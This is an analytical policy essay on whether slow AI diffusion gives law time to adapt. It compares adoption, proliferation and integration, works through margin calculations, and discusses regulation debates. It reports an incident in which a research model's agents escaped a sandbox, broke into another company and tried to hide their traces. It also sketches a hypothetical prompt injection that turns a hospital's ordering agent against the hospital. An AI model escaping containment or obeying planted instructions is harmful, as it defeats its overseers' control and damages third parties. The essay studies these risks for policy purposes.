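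OpenAI said the activity was driven by a research model it did not intend to release. Scientific American reported that the disclosed damage was limited. It also quoted Joshua Saxe, a security specialist who had worked at Meta, as saying that such tests were routine. He thought the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems.

The research model helped break into another company even though it was not available, no customer had adopted it, no other actor could run it, and no institution had rebuilt its work around it. The first premise of the time-to-adapt argument, that AI affects society only as it diffuses, is therefore false if it is meant to cover every effect.

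If deployment includes a developer's own experiments, the guide's sentence is true, because OpenAI deployed the agents when it gave them tools and set them to work. But the sentence is then much less useful. A risk can appear before there is a product for a regulator to inspect or a customer to reject, and the long causal chain is missing.

Narayanan and Kapoor did not make this defence. In their September 2026 reply, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admit that the original essay paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation. They say they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They also underplayed how uneven AI's abilities are across tasks, and so underestimated how quickly it could improve at cyberattacks.

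Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that the July break-in was mainly a security failure. Alignment changes a model so that it is less likely to act harmfully, whereas *AI control* adds safeguards outside the model, such as limits on what an agent can reach. They think known control methods would have prevented the break-in, and that companies should be liable for what their agents do. They also say control is not a solved problem and will need more investment as agents improve. This seems a fair account of the incident, but it makes safety depend on the competence of a few companies while outsiders may not know what those companies are testing.

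They also think the incident supports what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces. If dangerous behaviour usually appears first in a mild form, society will have warning before it becomes severe. One incident can't establish this pattern, and the warning helps only if someone reports it. AEI's *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* notes that the incident would not have triggered reporting under the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois or New York.

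John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was more sceptical about the incident's importance. He said in Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’* that OpenAI was presenting its technology as dangerous to make it look powerful. He also argued that a model that can break into systems can help secure them, so attackers and defenders with comparable models might be evenly matched. That may be true once a model is widely available, but before release only the developer has it, so Hugging Face could not have used OpenAI's research model to check its own systems in advance.

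In the September reply, Narayanan and Kapoor also make a concession about misuse that could matter more than the incident. In 2025 they wrote that better tools for finding flaws tended to favour defenders. They now think it plausible that advances in AI agents will upset the balance in cybersecurity, and they call for urgent action although they remain uncertain. They still see reasons to doubt that there will be a wave of AI-driven crime. They argue that most cybercriminals use surprisingly simple methods and have more trouble making money from an attack than carrying one out. If so, crime might grow more slowly than the number of people who can run a capable model. This argument is less reassuring about attackers who want to disrupt a hospital and don't need to be paid.

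None of this affects the prediction that firms and public institutions will take decades to reorganise around AI, since a laboratory accident doesn't show how fast a hospital can change its procedures. But it does affect where law has to apply. In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor approved of regulators focusing more on how AI is used than on how it is developed, with exceptions such as transparency requirements. By September 2026 they were also calling for standards on how AI companies run themselves, which could bind a developer before it had released anything.

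## How do arguments about legal timing slide between the three meanings?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that jobs will change slowly because AI diffuses slowly, but they make a separate argument about misuse. Someone who remembers only that "AI diffuses slowly" can easily lose that distinction and equivocate, letting a key word change meaning between the premises of an argument.

The time-to-adapt argument can fail in the same way. Suppose someone argues that AI can do harm only once it diffuses, because a criminal has to get hold of a model before misusing it, and that AI diffuses slowly, because hospitals and courts take decades to change how they work. They conclude that misuse will also arrive slowly. "Diffuses" means proliferation in the first premise and integration in the second, so even if both are true, they don't show when the criminal will have the model.

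### The argument on each reading

The argument that law has time to adapt has two premises about AI, that it has its effects only after it diffuses and that it diffuses slowly compared with lawmaking. A simple check is to give "diffuses" one meaning throughout and ask whether both premises still hold.

| Meaning of "diffuses" | Do effects wait for it? | Is it slow? | Effects for which both premises hold |
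|---|---|---|---|
| User adoption | Yes, for harms that grow with the number of users, such as dependence on chatbots | No. Most working-age Americans used generative AI within four years of ChatGPT's release | None that need only a large number of users |
| Proliferation | Yes, for misuse by people whom every provider would refuse | No. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months | None, for capabilities that open-weight developers soon match |
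| Integration | Yes, for economy-wide productivity gains and for errors by institutions that rely on AI | Mostly, though some organisations move quickly | Gradual change in the economy and in how institutions work |

Both premises hold only for integration, and only for effects that require organisations to change. Some effects can occur without any of the three processes. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model they ran on.

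Evidence about one process can still support a conclusion about another if the writer explains how the two are connected. For example, very low adoption is good evidence of low integration because integration depends partly on use. The arguments below go wrong, or could, where that explanation is missing.

### From slow integration to slow misuse

In early 2026, the trading firm Citadel Securities drew a fair conclusion from slow diffusion. It argued that AI might improve itself faster and faster without businesses adopting it any faster. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) quotes its conclusion: "The risk of displacement declines with a slower pace of adoption." As evidence, Citadel cited the S-shaped curve of earlier technologies, the cost of reorganising a company and the likelihood of new regulation. Although it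 wrote "adoption", most of this evidence concerns integration, and so does the conclusion, since an employer usually has to reorganise work before it can do without many of its workers. Citadel keeps to the same meaning throughout, and its conclusion concerns only jobs.

The blogger at Offsetting Behaviour agreed but raised a doubt about new firms. If companies that use AI well become much more productive, they could take customers from those that don't. Suppose five of the 100 firms in an industry rebuild their work around AI and win half of its sales. Integration is then 5 per cent by number of firms and 50 per cent by sales, and people at the other 95 firms may lose their jobs although their employers never changed anything. Citadel's inference holds if "adoption" means reorganised firms' share of the industry's output, but is much weaker if it means the behaviour of a typical firm.

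Paul Ohm's Jotwell review comes closer to moving from integration to danger without support. Ohm illustrated diffusion with law firms taking up a research tool. He then reported Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that "much more innovation and diffusion will need to happen" before anyone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) or faces the catastrophes that might come with it. AGI usually means AI that can do most of what people can do. On Ohm's account, the necessary steps are slow because they involve changes across society, which buying more chips can't speed up.

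As evidence, he took a metaphor from them, the "ladder of generality". But in the original Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the ladder describes progress in AI methods. Each rung lets a programmer get a computer to do a new task with less effort. With machine learning, for example, the programmer collects examples instead of working out rules by hand. In the essay's own terms, climbing the ladder is mainly invention. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that sudden improvements in methods are "certainly possible" and claim only that these don't translate directly into economic effects. A laboratory could therefore build a far more capable model while law firms were still deciding whether to buy its predecessor.

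Part of Ohm's inference still holds. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system will have to prove itself in less important decisions before an organisation trusts it with important ones. Slow integration therefore delays a catastrophe that requires many institutions to hand over important decisions, but not one that requires only a capable model and someone willing to misuse it. For misuse, an argument for patience has to rest on how well people can defend themselves, as Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument does.

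Slow integration can even make a sudden danger harder to foresee. Sarma and colleagues point out that if capabilities improve quickly in laboratories but spread slowly through the economy, outsiders may know little about them until a company decides to deploy them. A legislator who judged the danger by how ordinary businesses used AI could then miss it.

### Did Narayanan and Kapoor call safety laws premature?

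In his Jotwell review, Ohm also makes the most direct claim that the normal-technology thesis is an argument for delaying legislation. He wrote that trying now to prevent the catastrophic harms of AGI, for instance through new AI safety laws, "would be premature". He supported this with a passage in which Narayanan and Kapoor say that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

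Ohm changed the last sentence of that passage. In his version, people will be better able to prepare for whatever comes next if and when "[AI models achieve 'superintelligence']". The bracketed words replace "the scenario we describe in Part II materializes". Part II of the Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a world in which AI is far more advanced than today but not superintelligent, and people and organisations remain in control. Narayanan and Kapoor think superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, is an incoherent idea. Their original sentence means that it will be easier to look beyond a world of advanced, controllable AI once that world exists. Ohm's version suggests that society can wait for superintelligence before preparing for what follows.

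The passage isn't about legislation either. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to explain why their essay looks no further ahead than it does.

Other parts of the essay better support Ohm's reading. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the question. They oppose licences for building powerful models and bans on open weights. They also sympathise with critics of the frontier AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Many of those critics thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority.

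But "premature" suggests that these would be good laws if legislators passed them later. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's main objections is that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Better evidence could answer this objection, so timing matters to some extent. Their other main objection, that concentrating AI in a few companies makes society more fragile, would be just as strong in ten years.

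Narayanan and Kapoor also want some laws soon. Their essay recommends transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, mandatory reporting of harmful incidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers and safety researchers. They expect such policies to help however AI develops, partly because the policies would produce the evidence that legislators now lack. By May 2026, they were complaining in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, that even measures with support on both sides, such as transparency and auditing, had led to no concrete federal action.

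Ohm limited the claim to "overly aggressive" safety laws and excluded laws on present harms. With that limit, he is roughly right about what Narayanan and Kapoor oppose, although timing is only part of their reason. It is a mistake to cite the review as showing that they consider all new AI safety law premature.

### From many users to transformed institutions

People who want faster legislation could make the opposite mistake. They might take the chart of ChatGPT's first 100 million users as proof that AI has diffused through society, then conclude that it has already transformed institutions and that law has come too late. That conclusion is about organisations, but the chart shows only how many people tried a chatbot. A town in which every teacher uses ChatGPT may still have the same curriculum, exams and rules on cheating as before.

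Sarma and colleagues describe a dispute in which this mistake would be easy to make. They ask how quickly AGI would transform the economy if someone built it, and list ChatGPT's early growth among the reasons to expect rapid diffusion. In their account, sceptics reply that "the relevant benchmark is deep economic integration, not user sign-ups". But the researchers add that people who expect rapid diffusion don't rest their case on sign-ups, and instead expect very capable systems to adapt to each organisation and solve their own deployment problems. That may be wrong, but it isn't equivocation, because it gives a reason why integration would speed up. Sarma and colleagues say that language models did most of the drafting of their RAND report, so its summary is weak evidence about what any particular advocate thinks.

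Sarma and colleagues also cite evidence that people can use AI without much benefit. In a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they used AI, yet believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. A study of the Danish labour market found that AI had very little effect through early 2024. These results show that use doesn't guarantee transformation. But both are now old, and the trial used tools from early 2025, so they don't show how much has changed since.

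People who say AI is being adopted quickly don't always want laws passed quickly. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* says that AI is being "integrated into nearly every sector of the U.S. economy", but calls the rush of state laws premature. Its stated reason is that inconsistent state laws would be expensive to comply with and would keep new firms out of the market. This reason concerns the laws themselves, so it doesn't depend on how fast AI is spreading.

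The phrase about nearly every sector is also easy to misread. It is true if it means that almost every sector has some firms that use AI. But if "integrated" means that firms have reorganised their work, the phrase goes well beyond the Census results, in which only about 8 per cent of firms used AI in four or more business functions.

An advocate of urgent legislation could still argue for urgency without claiming that institutions have changed. Some harms, such as delusions that a chatbot encourages, require only user adoption, and hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. That is a reason for legislators to act soon on those harms, but it doesn't mean they are too late to influence how hospitals use AI.

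Slow integration may be a reason to pass some laws quickly. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor give two American examples of law that helped a technology spread. The ESIGN Act of 2000 made electronic signatures legally valid, which gave people more confidence in online transactions. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration set clear rules for small drones, and the number of registered drones and certified pilots then rose rapidly. If a hospital is holding back from using AI because nobody knows who would be liable for its mistakes, a legislature that waits for the hospital to adopt it first will prolong the delay.

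Such rules can also be badly designed. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating a whole field such as insurance as high-risk, because its tasks range from deciding claims automatically to reading text from a scanned form. A legislature could still clarify liability for claims decisions without imposing the same duties on the use of software that reads forms.

### From few hours of use to little harm

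Low intensity of use could mislead people in another way. Generative AI assists with about one work hour in sixteen, so someone might conclude that the public has little exposure to its harms. That would follow only if every hour of use were about equally risky. Otherwise, total harm depends on which uses fill the hours:

total harm = h₁r₁ + h₂r₂ + h₃r₃ + …

Here h is the number of hours people spend on each use, and r is the average harm per hour of that use. A few hours spent making sexual images of classmates add far more to the total than a million hours of correcting spelling, for which r is close to zero.

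Hours of use can also vary widely between people. Suppose 990 of a chatbot's 1,000 users spend five minutes a day with it and the other ten spend five hours. The average is only about eight minutes. If long conversations make people dependent, the ten heavy users face most of the danger, and a regulator can learn almost nothing about them from the average.

A commentator in the National Law Review makes a similar but better-founded argument, opposing hurried legislation because new AI capabilities "have not poisoned our information ecosystem", despite widespread fear that they would. This argument is based on the harm people have observed, which is more direct evidence than the number of hours they spend using AI. It still requires some reason to believe that researchers would have noticed the harm, which might build up gradually or be hard to distinguish from the damage social media had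 already done. The finding also covers only one kind of harm, so it wouldn't justify delaying a law on medical errors or cyberattacks.

Figures on intensity support patience about harms that build up over many hours of ordinary use. If office workers lose a skill only after relying on AI for most of their working day, and few rely on it that much, legislators probably have time to study the problem. For other harms, a regulator would learn more from the number of very heavy users, or from how often people use AI for the dangerous task.

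### From unstoppable proliferation to pointless rules

Some opponents of AI regulation argue that no government can keep powerful AI from spreading. Even if they are right, rules for the companies building the most advanced models may not be pointless, because people those companies turn away may not soon have access to an equally good open-weight model.

Adam Thierer (2025), a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, came close to this in April 2025, when he testified to a US House subcommittee at a hearing about DeepSeek. The company's R1 model had alarmed American politicians that January. Thierer listed the models that Alibaba, Tencent and the start-up Manus had released within two months of R1. He concluded that "traditional containment strategies won't work", because export controls could not hold back all of China's advances. A few paragraphs later, he asked Congress to override or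 suspend almost 1,000 state and local AI proposals.

Thierer argued that the United States has to stay ahead of China, and that a confusing patchwork of state rules would slow it down. A careless reader could take him to mean that regulating American developers is useless because China has the technology anyway, but his conclusion doesn't depend on proliferation making rules futile. It does depend on the rules slowing American developers enough to affect whether the country stays ahead, and the list of Chinese models is no evidence of that. Requiring every developer to obtain a licence might delay American models by months, while requiring them to report serious incidents probably wouldn't.

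AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* gives a more general version of the premise, arguing that comparing AI with nuclear technology risks inflating expectations about how well the international community can control the proliferation of models. That is probably true, but a rule for developers may have a purpose other than keeping a capability scarce. A requirement to isolate dangerous experiments might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, and it would have been just as useful if ten other companies had had similar models.

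Rules can also help defenders prepare before a capability proliferates. Suppose a rule requires the developer of the flaw-finding model to warn hospital software makers four months before an equally capable open-weight model appears. The warning won't stop attackers from getting the open-weight model, but the software makers will have repaired some of the worst flaws by then. Without the rule, they might not start repairs until attackers have the model.

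Kapoor and Narayanan accept the same premise and also support some rules. In the Knight First Amendment Institute reply, they consider voluntary commitments to let evaluators test models before release a fairly mild intervention. They also think proponents of stronger controls should say where they would stop, for instance whether they would restrict the movement of researchers between countries. This objection applies less to a law that requires only testing and reporting, because such a law isn't meant to keep the capability scarce and so hasn't failed when a rival publishes the weights.

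They also give a relevant historical example, although they use it to warn against overreaction. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that originally made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that became law applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. Congress had little hope of removing such instructions from the internet, but it could still punish people who supplied them to a bomber.

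Proliferation creates a serious problem for laws that identify the most advanced models by a fixed amount of computing. In the Lawfare article *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, Dickinson and Frazier (2025) criticise this approach in California's vetoed bill and in New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill. Legislators meant to cover only the largest models, but many more will pass the same threshold as computing gets cheaper. If the computing needed to reach the threshold costs $50 million and its price falls by a third each year, it will cost about $10 million after four years. A rule written for a handful of wealthy companies would then apply to many smaller ones.

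The threshold can also miss models that matter. As training methods get more efficient, a model as dangerous as those the law covered in 2025 might fall below the threshold in 2028. A law on frontier developers should therefore specify how an agency will update the threshold, or refer to what models can do, but this flaw doesn't make the law pointless.

### Arguments that don't need slow diffusion

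Some of the best-known arguments about when to regulate AI avoid these mistakes because they don't start from the speed of diffusion. The legal scholar Salib (2025), who favors acting soon, writes in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* that he is puzzled by writers who believe near-future AI could kill thousands or even millions of people and yet oppose targeted laws against such disasters. The danger he describes comes from what a model can do, and a single attack could cause it, so low adoption figures don't rebut his argument. A critic would have to argue that the capability is further off than he thinks or that the proposed laws wouldn't help.

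Dickinson and Frazier declare that "Time is not of the essence", and AI companions are among their examples. They accept that AI is advancing faster than legislatures can act, though the phrase alone sounds like a claim that AI is spreading slowly. In an earlier article for The Fulcrum, Frazier treated rapid adoption as leaving Congress less time. He and Dickinson counsel patience because hasty laws contain mistakes and legislatures seldom correct them. They cite a Californian rule on flammable furniture that in effect became a national standard, after which potentially toxic flame retardants spread across the country.

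In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) uses ideas from finance to make the related point that changing the rules for every innovation risks getting governance wrong. The right to postpone an investment is valuable because the investor can learn more before committing money. A legislature that postpones a law may gain in a similar way.

Even so, both arguments need an estimate of the harm done during the delay. Suppose waiting two years would produce a better law that saves society $300 million. If the harm in the meantime costs $100 million a year, waiting is worthwhile because the harm totals only $200 million. If the harm doubles to $200 million in the second year, the total is $300 million and the advantage disappears. Whether it doubles depends on what causes it. For chatbot dependence, one would look at how fast heavy use is growing, and for automated cyberattacks, at how quickly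 attackers get better models. Neither rate can be worked out from a general statement that AI diffuses slowly.

Dickinson and Frazier propose ways to make early laws less risky. A *sunset clause* makes a law expire unless legislators renew it, and a *sunrise clause* delays it until, for example, an agency has the staff to enforce it. If such clauses work, they reduce the expected cost of mistakes and therefore the benefit of waiting. In the example, a sunset clause that cut this cost to $150 million would make waiting no longer worthwhile, even if the harm stayed at $100 million a year. Because Dickinson and Frazier doubt that legislators will take the trouble to review their own laws, they prefer to rely on courts.

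Courts can apply existing law to AI without a new statute, for instance by holding a company liable when it keeps publishing a chatbot's false and damaging claims about someone. But they can act only after a victim sues, and the victim needs someone to sue. A patient whose hospital relied on a faulty AI product can realistically find a defendant, but a business attacked by an anonymous criminal with an open-weight model is less likely to, unless the court is willing to hold the model's developer responsible.

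### Restricting and promoting "diffusion" in US policy

American policymakers have used "diffusion" both for something to restrict and for something to encourage. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 limited who could obtain advanced chips and the weights of closed models. That July, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan promoted AI adoption. The two administrations disagreed about many things, including the diffusion rule, but these two aims are compatible because the first concerns proliferation and the second concerns domestic use.

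Thierer's testimony, which came between the two documents, shows how many meanings "diffusion" can cover in a single text. He warned Congress not to let fear-based policies "impede American AI development and diffusion". In an essay attached to the testimony, he cited Jeffrey Ding's book, where the word mainly means integration. He also said that China understands the value of "rapid, widespread AI diffusion", and gave as evidence that it was flooding the market with effective AI systems, a use closer to availability and user adoption. Then he recommended letting open-source AI "blossom globally", which would speed up proliferation. Thierer favours all of these, so the ambiguity barely weakens his own case. But a legislator who agreed with him about integrating AI into American factories could still object to the worldwide release of a model that writes working cyberattacks.

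Neither government document establishes how fast AI is spreading. Officials who promote adoption presumably think businesses and agencies use AI too little, but that does not show how soon a criminal group will have a capable model. Officials who restrict chips and weights worry about who might obtain them, which is not evidence that American hospitals are changing quickly.

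## For which harms does slow diffusion give law time?

How long a law on AI can wait depends on the harm it addresses. Some harms may become common on the day a company releases a feature, while others can't become common until thousands of organisations have changed how they work.

### Matching harms to processes

Emotional reliance on chatbots depends on user adoption, especially on how many people become heavy users. Developers can miss the problem in testing. In their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor write that Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", went wrong in long conversations, and that its developers had evidently not expected users to exchange more than a handful of messages with it.

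Criminal misuse depends mainly on proliferation, because a persistent criminal needs a model that no provider controls. Some criminals will get help from a commercial chatbot by disguising their requests, so some misuse can start earlier.

Job loss and automated decisions depend mostly on integration. An insurer can't lay off its claims staff until its software and remaining employees can handle claims without them. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans has to connect the model to customers' records and decide who will hear complaints.

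Some jobs are exceptions. Narayanan and Kapoor note that copywriters and translators have already suffered substantial job losses. A shop owner can have a chatbot write a leaflet instead of hiring a copywriter, without reorganising the shop. This kind of freelance work can disappear as fast as customers start using AI.

Employers can also automate decisions without integrating AI into their systems. Suppose a recruiter pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot and interviews only the five people it ranks highest. The employer has bought no hiring software, but the chatbot's ranking has in effect eliminated 35 applicants. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) explains that the European Commission's draft guidance on high-risk AI takes into account how much a system actually influences such decisions. A system may count as high-risk even if a person formally makes the final choice.

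Some harms need two processes at once. Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent order its medicines, and a criminal sends the hospital an email with hidden instructions that trick the agent into cancelling the orders. The criminal needs a model good enough to write instructions that work, and the hospital needs to have given an agent control over its orders. If criminals have such a model after four months but hospitals take five years to hand over ordering, the attack can't become common for five years. When a harm needs both processes, the slower one sets the date:

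T = max(T₁, T₂)

For sexual deepfakes, either process is enough. A teenager can use a popular app with weak safeguards or run an open-weight model at home, so the faster process determines how much time the law has, and the formula becomes T = min(T₁, T₂). With the same figures of 4 and 60 months, a legislator would have 60 months when a harm requires both processes and 4 months when either is enough.

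### Calculating the margin

The *margin* is the time until a harm can occur at scale, minus the time the law needs to respond:

M = T − L

If the margin is positive, a law can take effect before the harm is widespread, provided legislators start work as soon as the new capability or product appears. If the margin is negative, the law will be late even if they start immediately.

We assume that the law needs 24 months to adapt, which is fairly optimistic. Under the original timetable, most of the EU AI Act's rules would apply 24 months after it entered into force in August 2024, and that period doesn't include the time legislators spent writing the Act.

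| Change | Process | Time until harm at scale | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models match a dangerous new capability | Proliferation | 4 months | −20 months |
| A provider turns on a new feature for all its existing users | User adoption | 0 months | −24 months |
| Firms and public bodies reorganise their work around AI | Integration | 120 months | +96 months |

The figure of −20 months equates having a capability with doing harm. A criminal group with a capable model still has to choose a target, break in and usually find a way to make money. The four-month lag is also at the short end of the estimates for cyber capabilities, and a seven-month lag would make the margin −17 months. The margin measures only how late the law is, so it is the same for 20 months of minor fraud as for 20 months of attacks on hospitals. A late law may still be useful because attacks will continue after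 it takes effect, but it can't recall the copies of a model that people already have.

The figure of −24 months is too pessimistic for emotional reliance, because nobody becomes dependent on a feature the day it appears. If dependence takes six months of heavy use, the margin is −18 months. The calculation also leaves out how easily a provider can undo the change. A company can obey a court order to switch off a feature for every user in an afternoon. A law on chatbots may therefore arrive later than a law on open-weight models and still do more good, although people who already depend on the feature may suffer when they lose it.

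The figure of +96 months leaves out everything that happens before year ten. The Bass curve used earlier (p = 0.03, q = 0.40) can illustrate this, since about 80 per cent of firms on it change within a decade. About 12 per cent have changed after three years and half after seven. If the harm becomes serious once 12 per cent of firms have reorganised, the margin is only 12 months. If it becomes serious at half, the margin is 60 months. The largest firms may also change first, in which case the harm could reach most workers before most firms have changed.

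The margin is the longest legislators can wait before starting, so they cannot forget about the subject in the meantime. A legislature that starts after nine years will finish in year eleven, a year too late.

### Does slow integration really give law eight years?

Law causes part of the ten-year delay, so changing the law could shorten it. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor mention credible concerns that existing rules for high-risk AI could lead to "runaway bureaucracy". A government that shares these concerns might remove some of the rules. If it let AI prescribe medicines without a doctor's signature, and hospitals then reorganised in four years instead of ten, the margin would fall from 96 months to 24. Someone who argues that AI needs fewer rules because it spreads slowly may therefore be relying on a delay that the rules helped to cause.

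Repealing a law takes time, though, and legislators can put new safeguards in the same bill. After a repeal, hospitals would still have old records systems, untrained staff and a fear of being sued. This is a good answer where a legislature has to vote on the change, but a weaker one where officials can stop enforcing a rule, as the US Commerce Department did with its diffusion rule in May 2025.

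A second difficulty is that legislatures and agencies can also be as slow to change as a hospital. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards, which companies would use to show that they comply, and the late creation of national enforcement authorities. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU mainly gave itself more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she wanted lighter rules rather than later ones. But the preamble supports her view that public bodies needed the extra time.

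A slow law can still take effect before the change it governs is complete. Under the new timetable, the rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring will apply 40 months after the AI Act entered into force. If a law takes 40 months instead of 24, the time left before a ten-year change is complete falls from 96 months to 80. Legislators would have to take more than a decade to miss that deadline, though Congress took 38 years to update its rule on food additives. The delay matters much more for people affected by early adopters. If the harm is serious once 12 per cent of firms have reorganised, which took three years in the example, a law that takes 40 months arrives four months late.

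Slow integration can also increase harm, because hospitals, schools and power companies may need AI to defend themselves against attackers who already use it. According to research by Sergej Epp, cited in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the median time attackers take to exploit a software flaw fell from 771 days in 2018 to about four hours by 2024, while defenders still take weeks or months to repair flaws. The median presumably covers only flaws that attackers have exploited, so a typical flaw is less dangerous than this suggests. The fall also came before the strongest models of 2026, so they can't have caused it.

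If attackers get a capable open-weight model after four months but a hospital needs ten years to rebuild its security work around AI, the hospital could be at a disadvantage for 116 months.

The hospital can reduce the danger without waiting ten years. A software maker can fix a flaw once and send the fix to every customer, and the hospital can keep backups and disconnect old equipment without using any AI. According to Resilient Cyber, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security tool patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so some organisations can integrate AI into this work quickly. These are good reasons to expect less damage, but not reasons for legislators to wait. If a harm persists because defenders are slow, a law to help them is useful as soon as it takes effect.

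The hardest objection to answer is the "dilemma of control", which David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described in 1980. When a technology is new, people can still control it but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that young technologies keep changing, and their effects become evident only as people put them into products, use them widely and make them part of social and economic life.

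The margin does not reflect how waiting can make a law more expensive to comply with and harder to pass. A law counts as on time whether it takes effect in year two or year ten. Suppose a group of hospitals replaces its night-time radiologists with one supplier's model. Requiring a radiologist to be available at night is cheap while the radiologists still work there. Ten years later, the hospitals would have to recruit and train replacements, and the supplier would have a strong interest in opposing the rule.

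But slow integration makes the dilemma less severe. If 12 per cent of hospitals reorganise in the first three years, legislators can study what happens to their patients while the other 88 per cent can still choose differently. Legislators wouldn't have this comparison if every hospital changed at once. Collingridge also proposed ways to keep a technology controllable, including keeping options open, managing entrenchment and making the technology's performance less sensitive to error. Genus and Stirling think writers who cite his dilemma tend to neglect these proposals.

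In the radiology example, a health ministry could require hospitals to keep enough radiologists to work without the model during the model's first five years. It could also forbid contracts that make it hard to change supplier. The ministry wouldn't need to predict which scans the model will misread. But it would have to make these rules before the radiologists leave, so some of the law has to come early even where integration takes ten years.

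### What can defenders do before a capability spreads?

Law looks hopelessly slow against proliferation, since a law that takes 24 months will arrive long after a capability that spreads in four. Helen Toner is more hopeful about what people can do before a capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she calls the time between a capability's first appearance in the leading models and its wide availability the *adaptation buffer*. During the buffer, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare.

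Toner argues that governments can't keep a dangerous capability scarce for long, because an attacker needs only a fixed level of capability, and reaching that level soon becomes cheaper. Export controls may still limit who can build the best model, but a terrorist group doesn't need the best model once an older one is good enough.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability. This is close to the resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Adaptation reduces the damage an attacker can do after getting the model, which makes a negative margin less dangerous. It doesn't change when the attacker gets the model, so T in the margin formula stays the same.

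Toner says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity, but she offers some examples. For cyberattacks, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, encourage companies to build the newest capabilities into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, improve disease monitoring, and invest in vaccines that work against many pathogens. Some of this could begin within months. A universal flu vaccine could not be ready in that time, so the buffer would mainly help governments start such a project.

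Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a new capability, and researchers could do so by forecasting it earlier. If researchers see a capability coming 12 months before any model has it, and open-weight models match it six months after it appears, defenders have 18 months to prepare. A law that takes 24 months would then be only six months late. Toner thought one such period had already begun when OpenAI wrote that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats.

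A developer can create a buffer by limiting who can use a new model. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which let selected companies use Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair flaws in their own software. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers could have tried to get around its safeguards on the first day. Instead, most of them had to wait for an open-weight equivalent, which took five to seven months according to the estimates by Anthropic and Barry.

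Defenders seem to have patched relatively few flaws in that time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written after the first status report, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) said that almost none had been patched and criticised Anthropic for not publishing the details. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers could have found many of the same flaws with models they already had, and restricting Mythos gave defenders less time than the dates suggest.

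The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public list five months into the project. It found 202 repaired flaws in 113 software projects, and a larger number of entries that were duplicates or that Anthropic had withdrawn. The list understates what the model found, because Anthropic says it has disclosed only some of the flaws. People have to check each flaw before it is disclosed, which Anthropic says is the slowest step.

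Even after someone has checked a flaw, disclosure takes time. Anthropic follows the usual software industry practice of publishing a flaw 90 days after finding it or about 45 days after a repair becomes available, whichever comes first. A six-month buffer covers only two consecutive 90-day periods. A better model can add thousands of flaws to the queue without helping to clear it, much as AI multiplied the code programmers produced without a similar increase in finished software. Adding people to check and repair flaws might therefore improve defence more than another month of restricted access.

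An agency that already has the necessary powers can act sooner than legislators who need 24 months to pass a new law. The European Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. If a capability spreads in four months, an agency that needs one month to act has three months to spare, while a new law would come 20 months too late. Legislators can gain this time by authorizing agencies in advance to take steps such as ordering urgent repairs or releasing money to hospitals.

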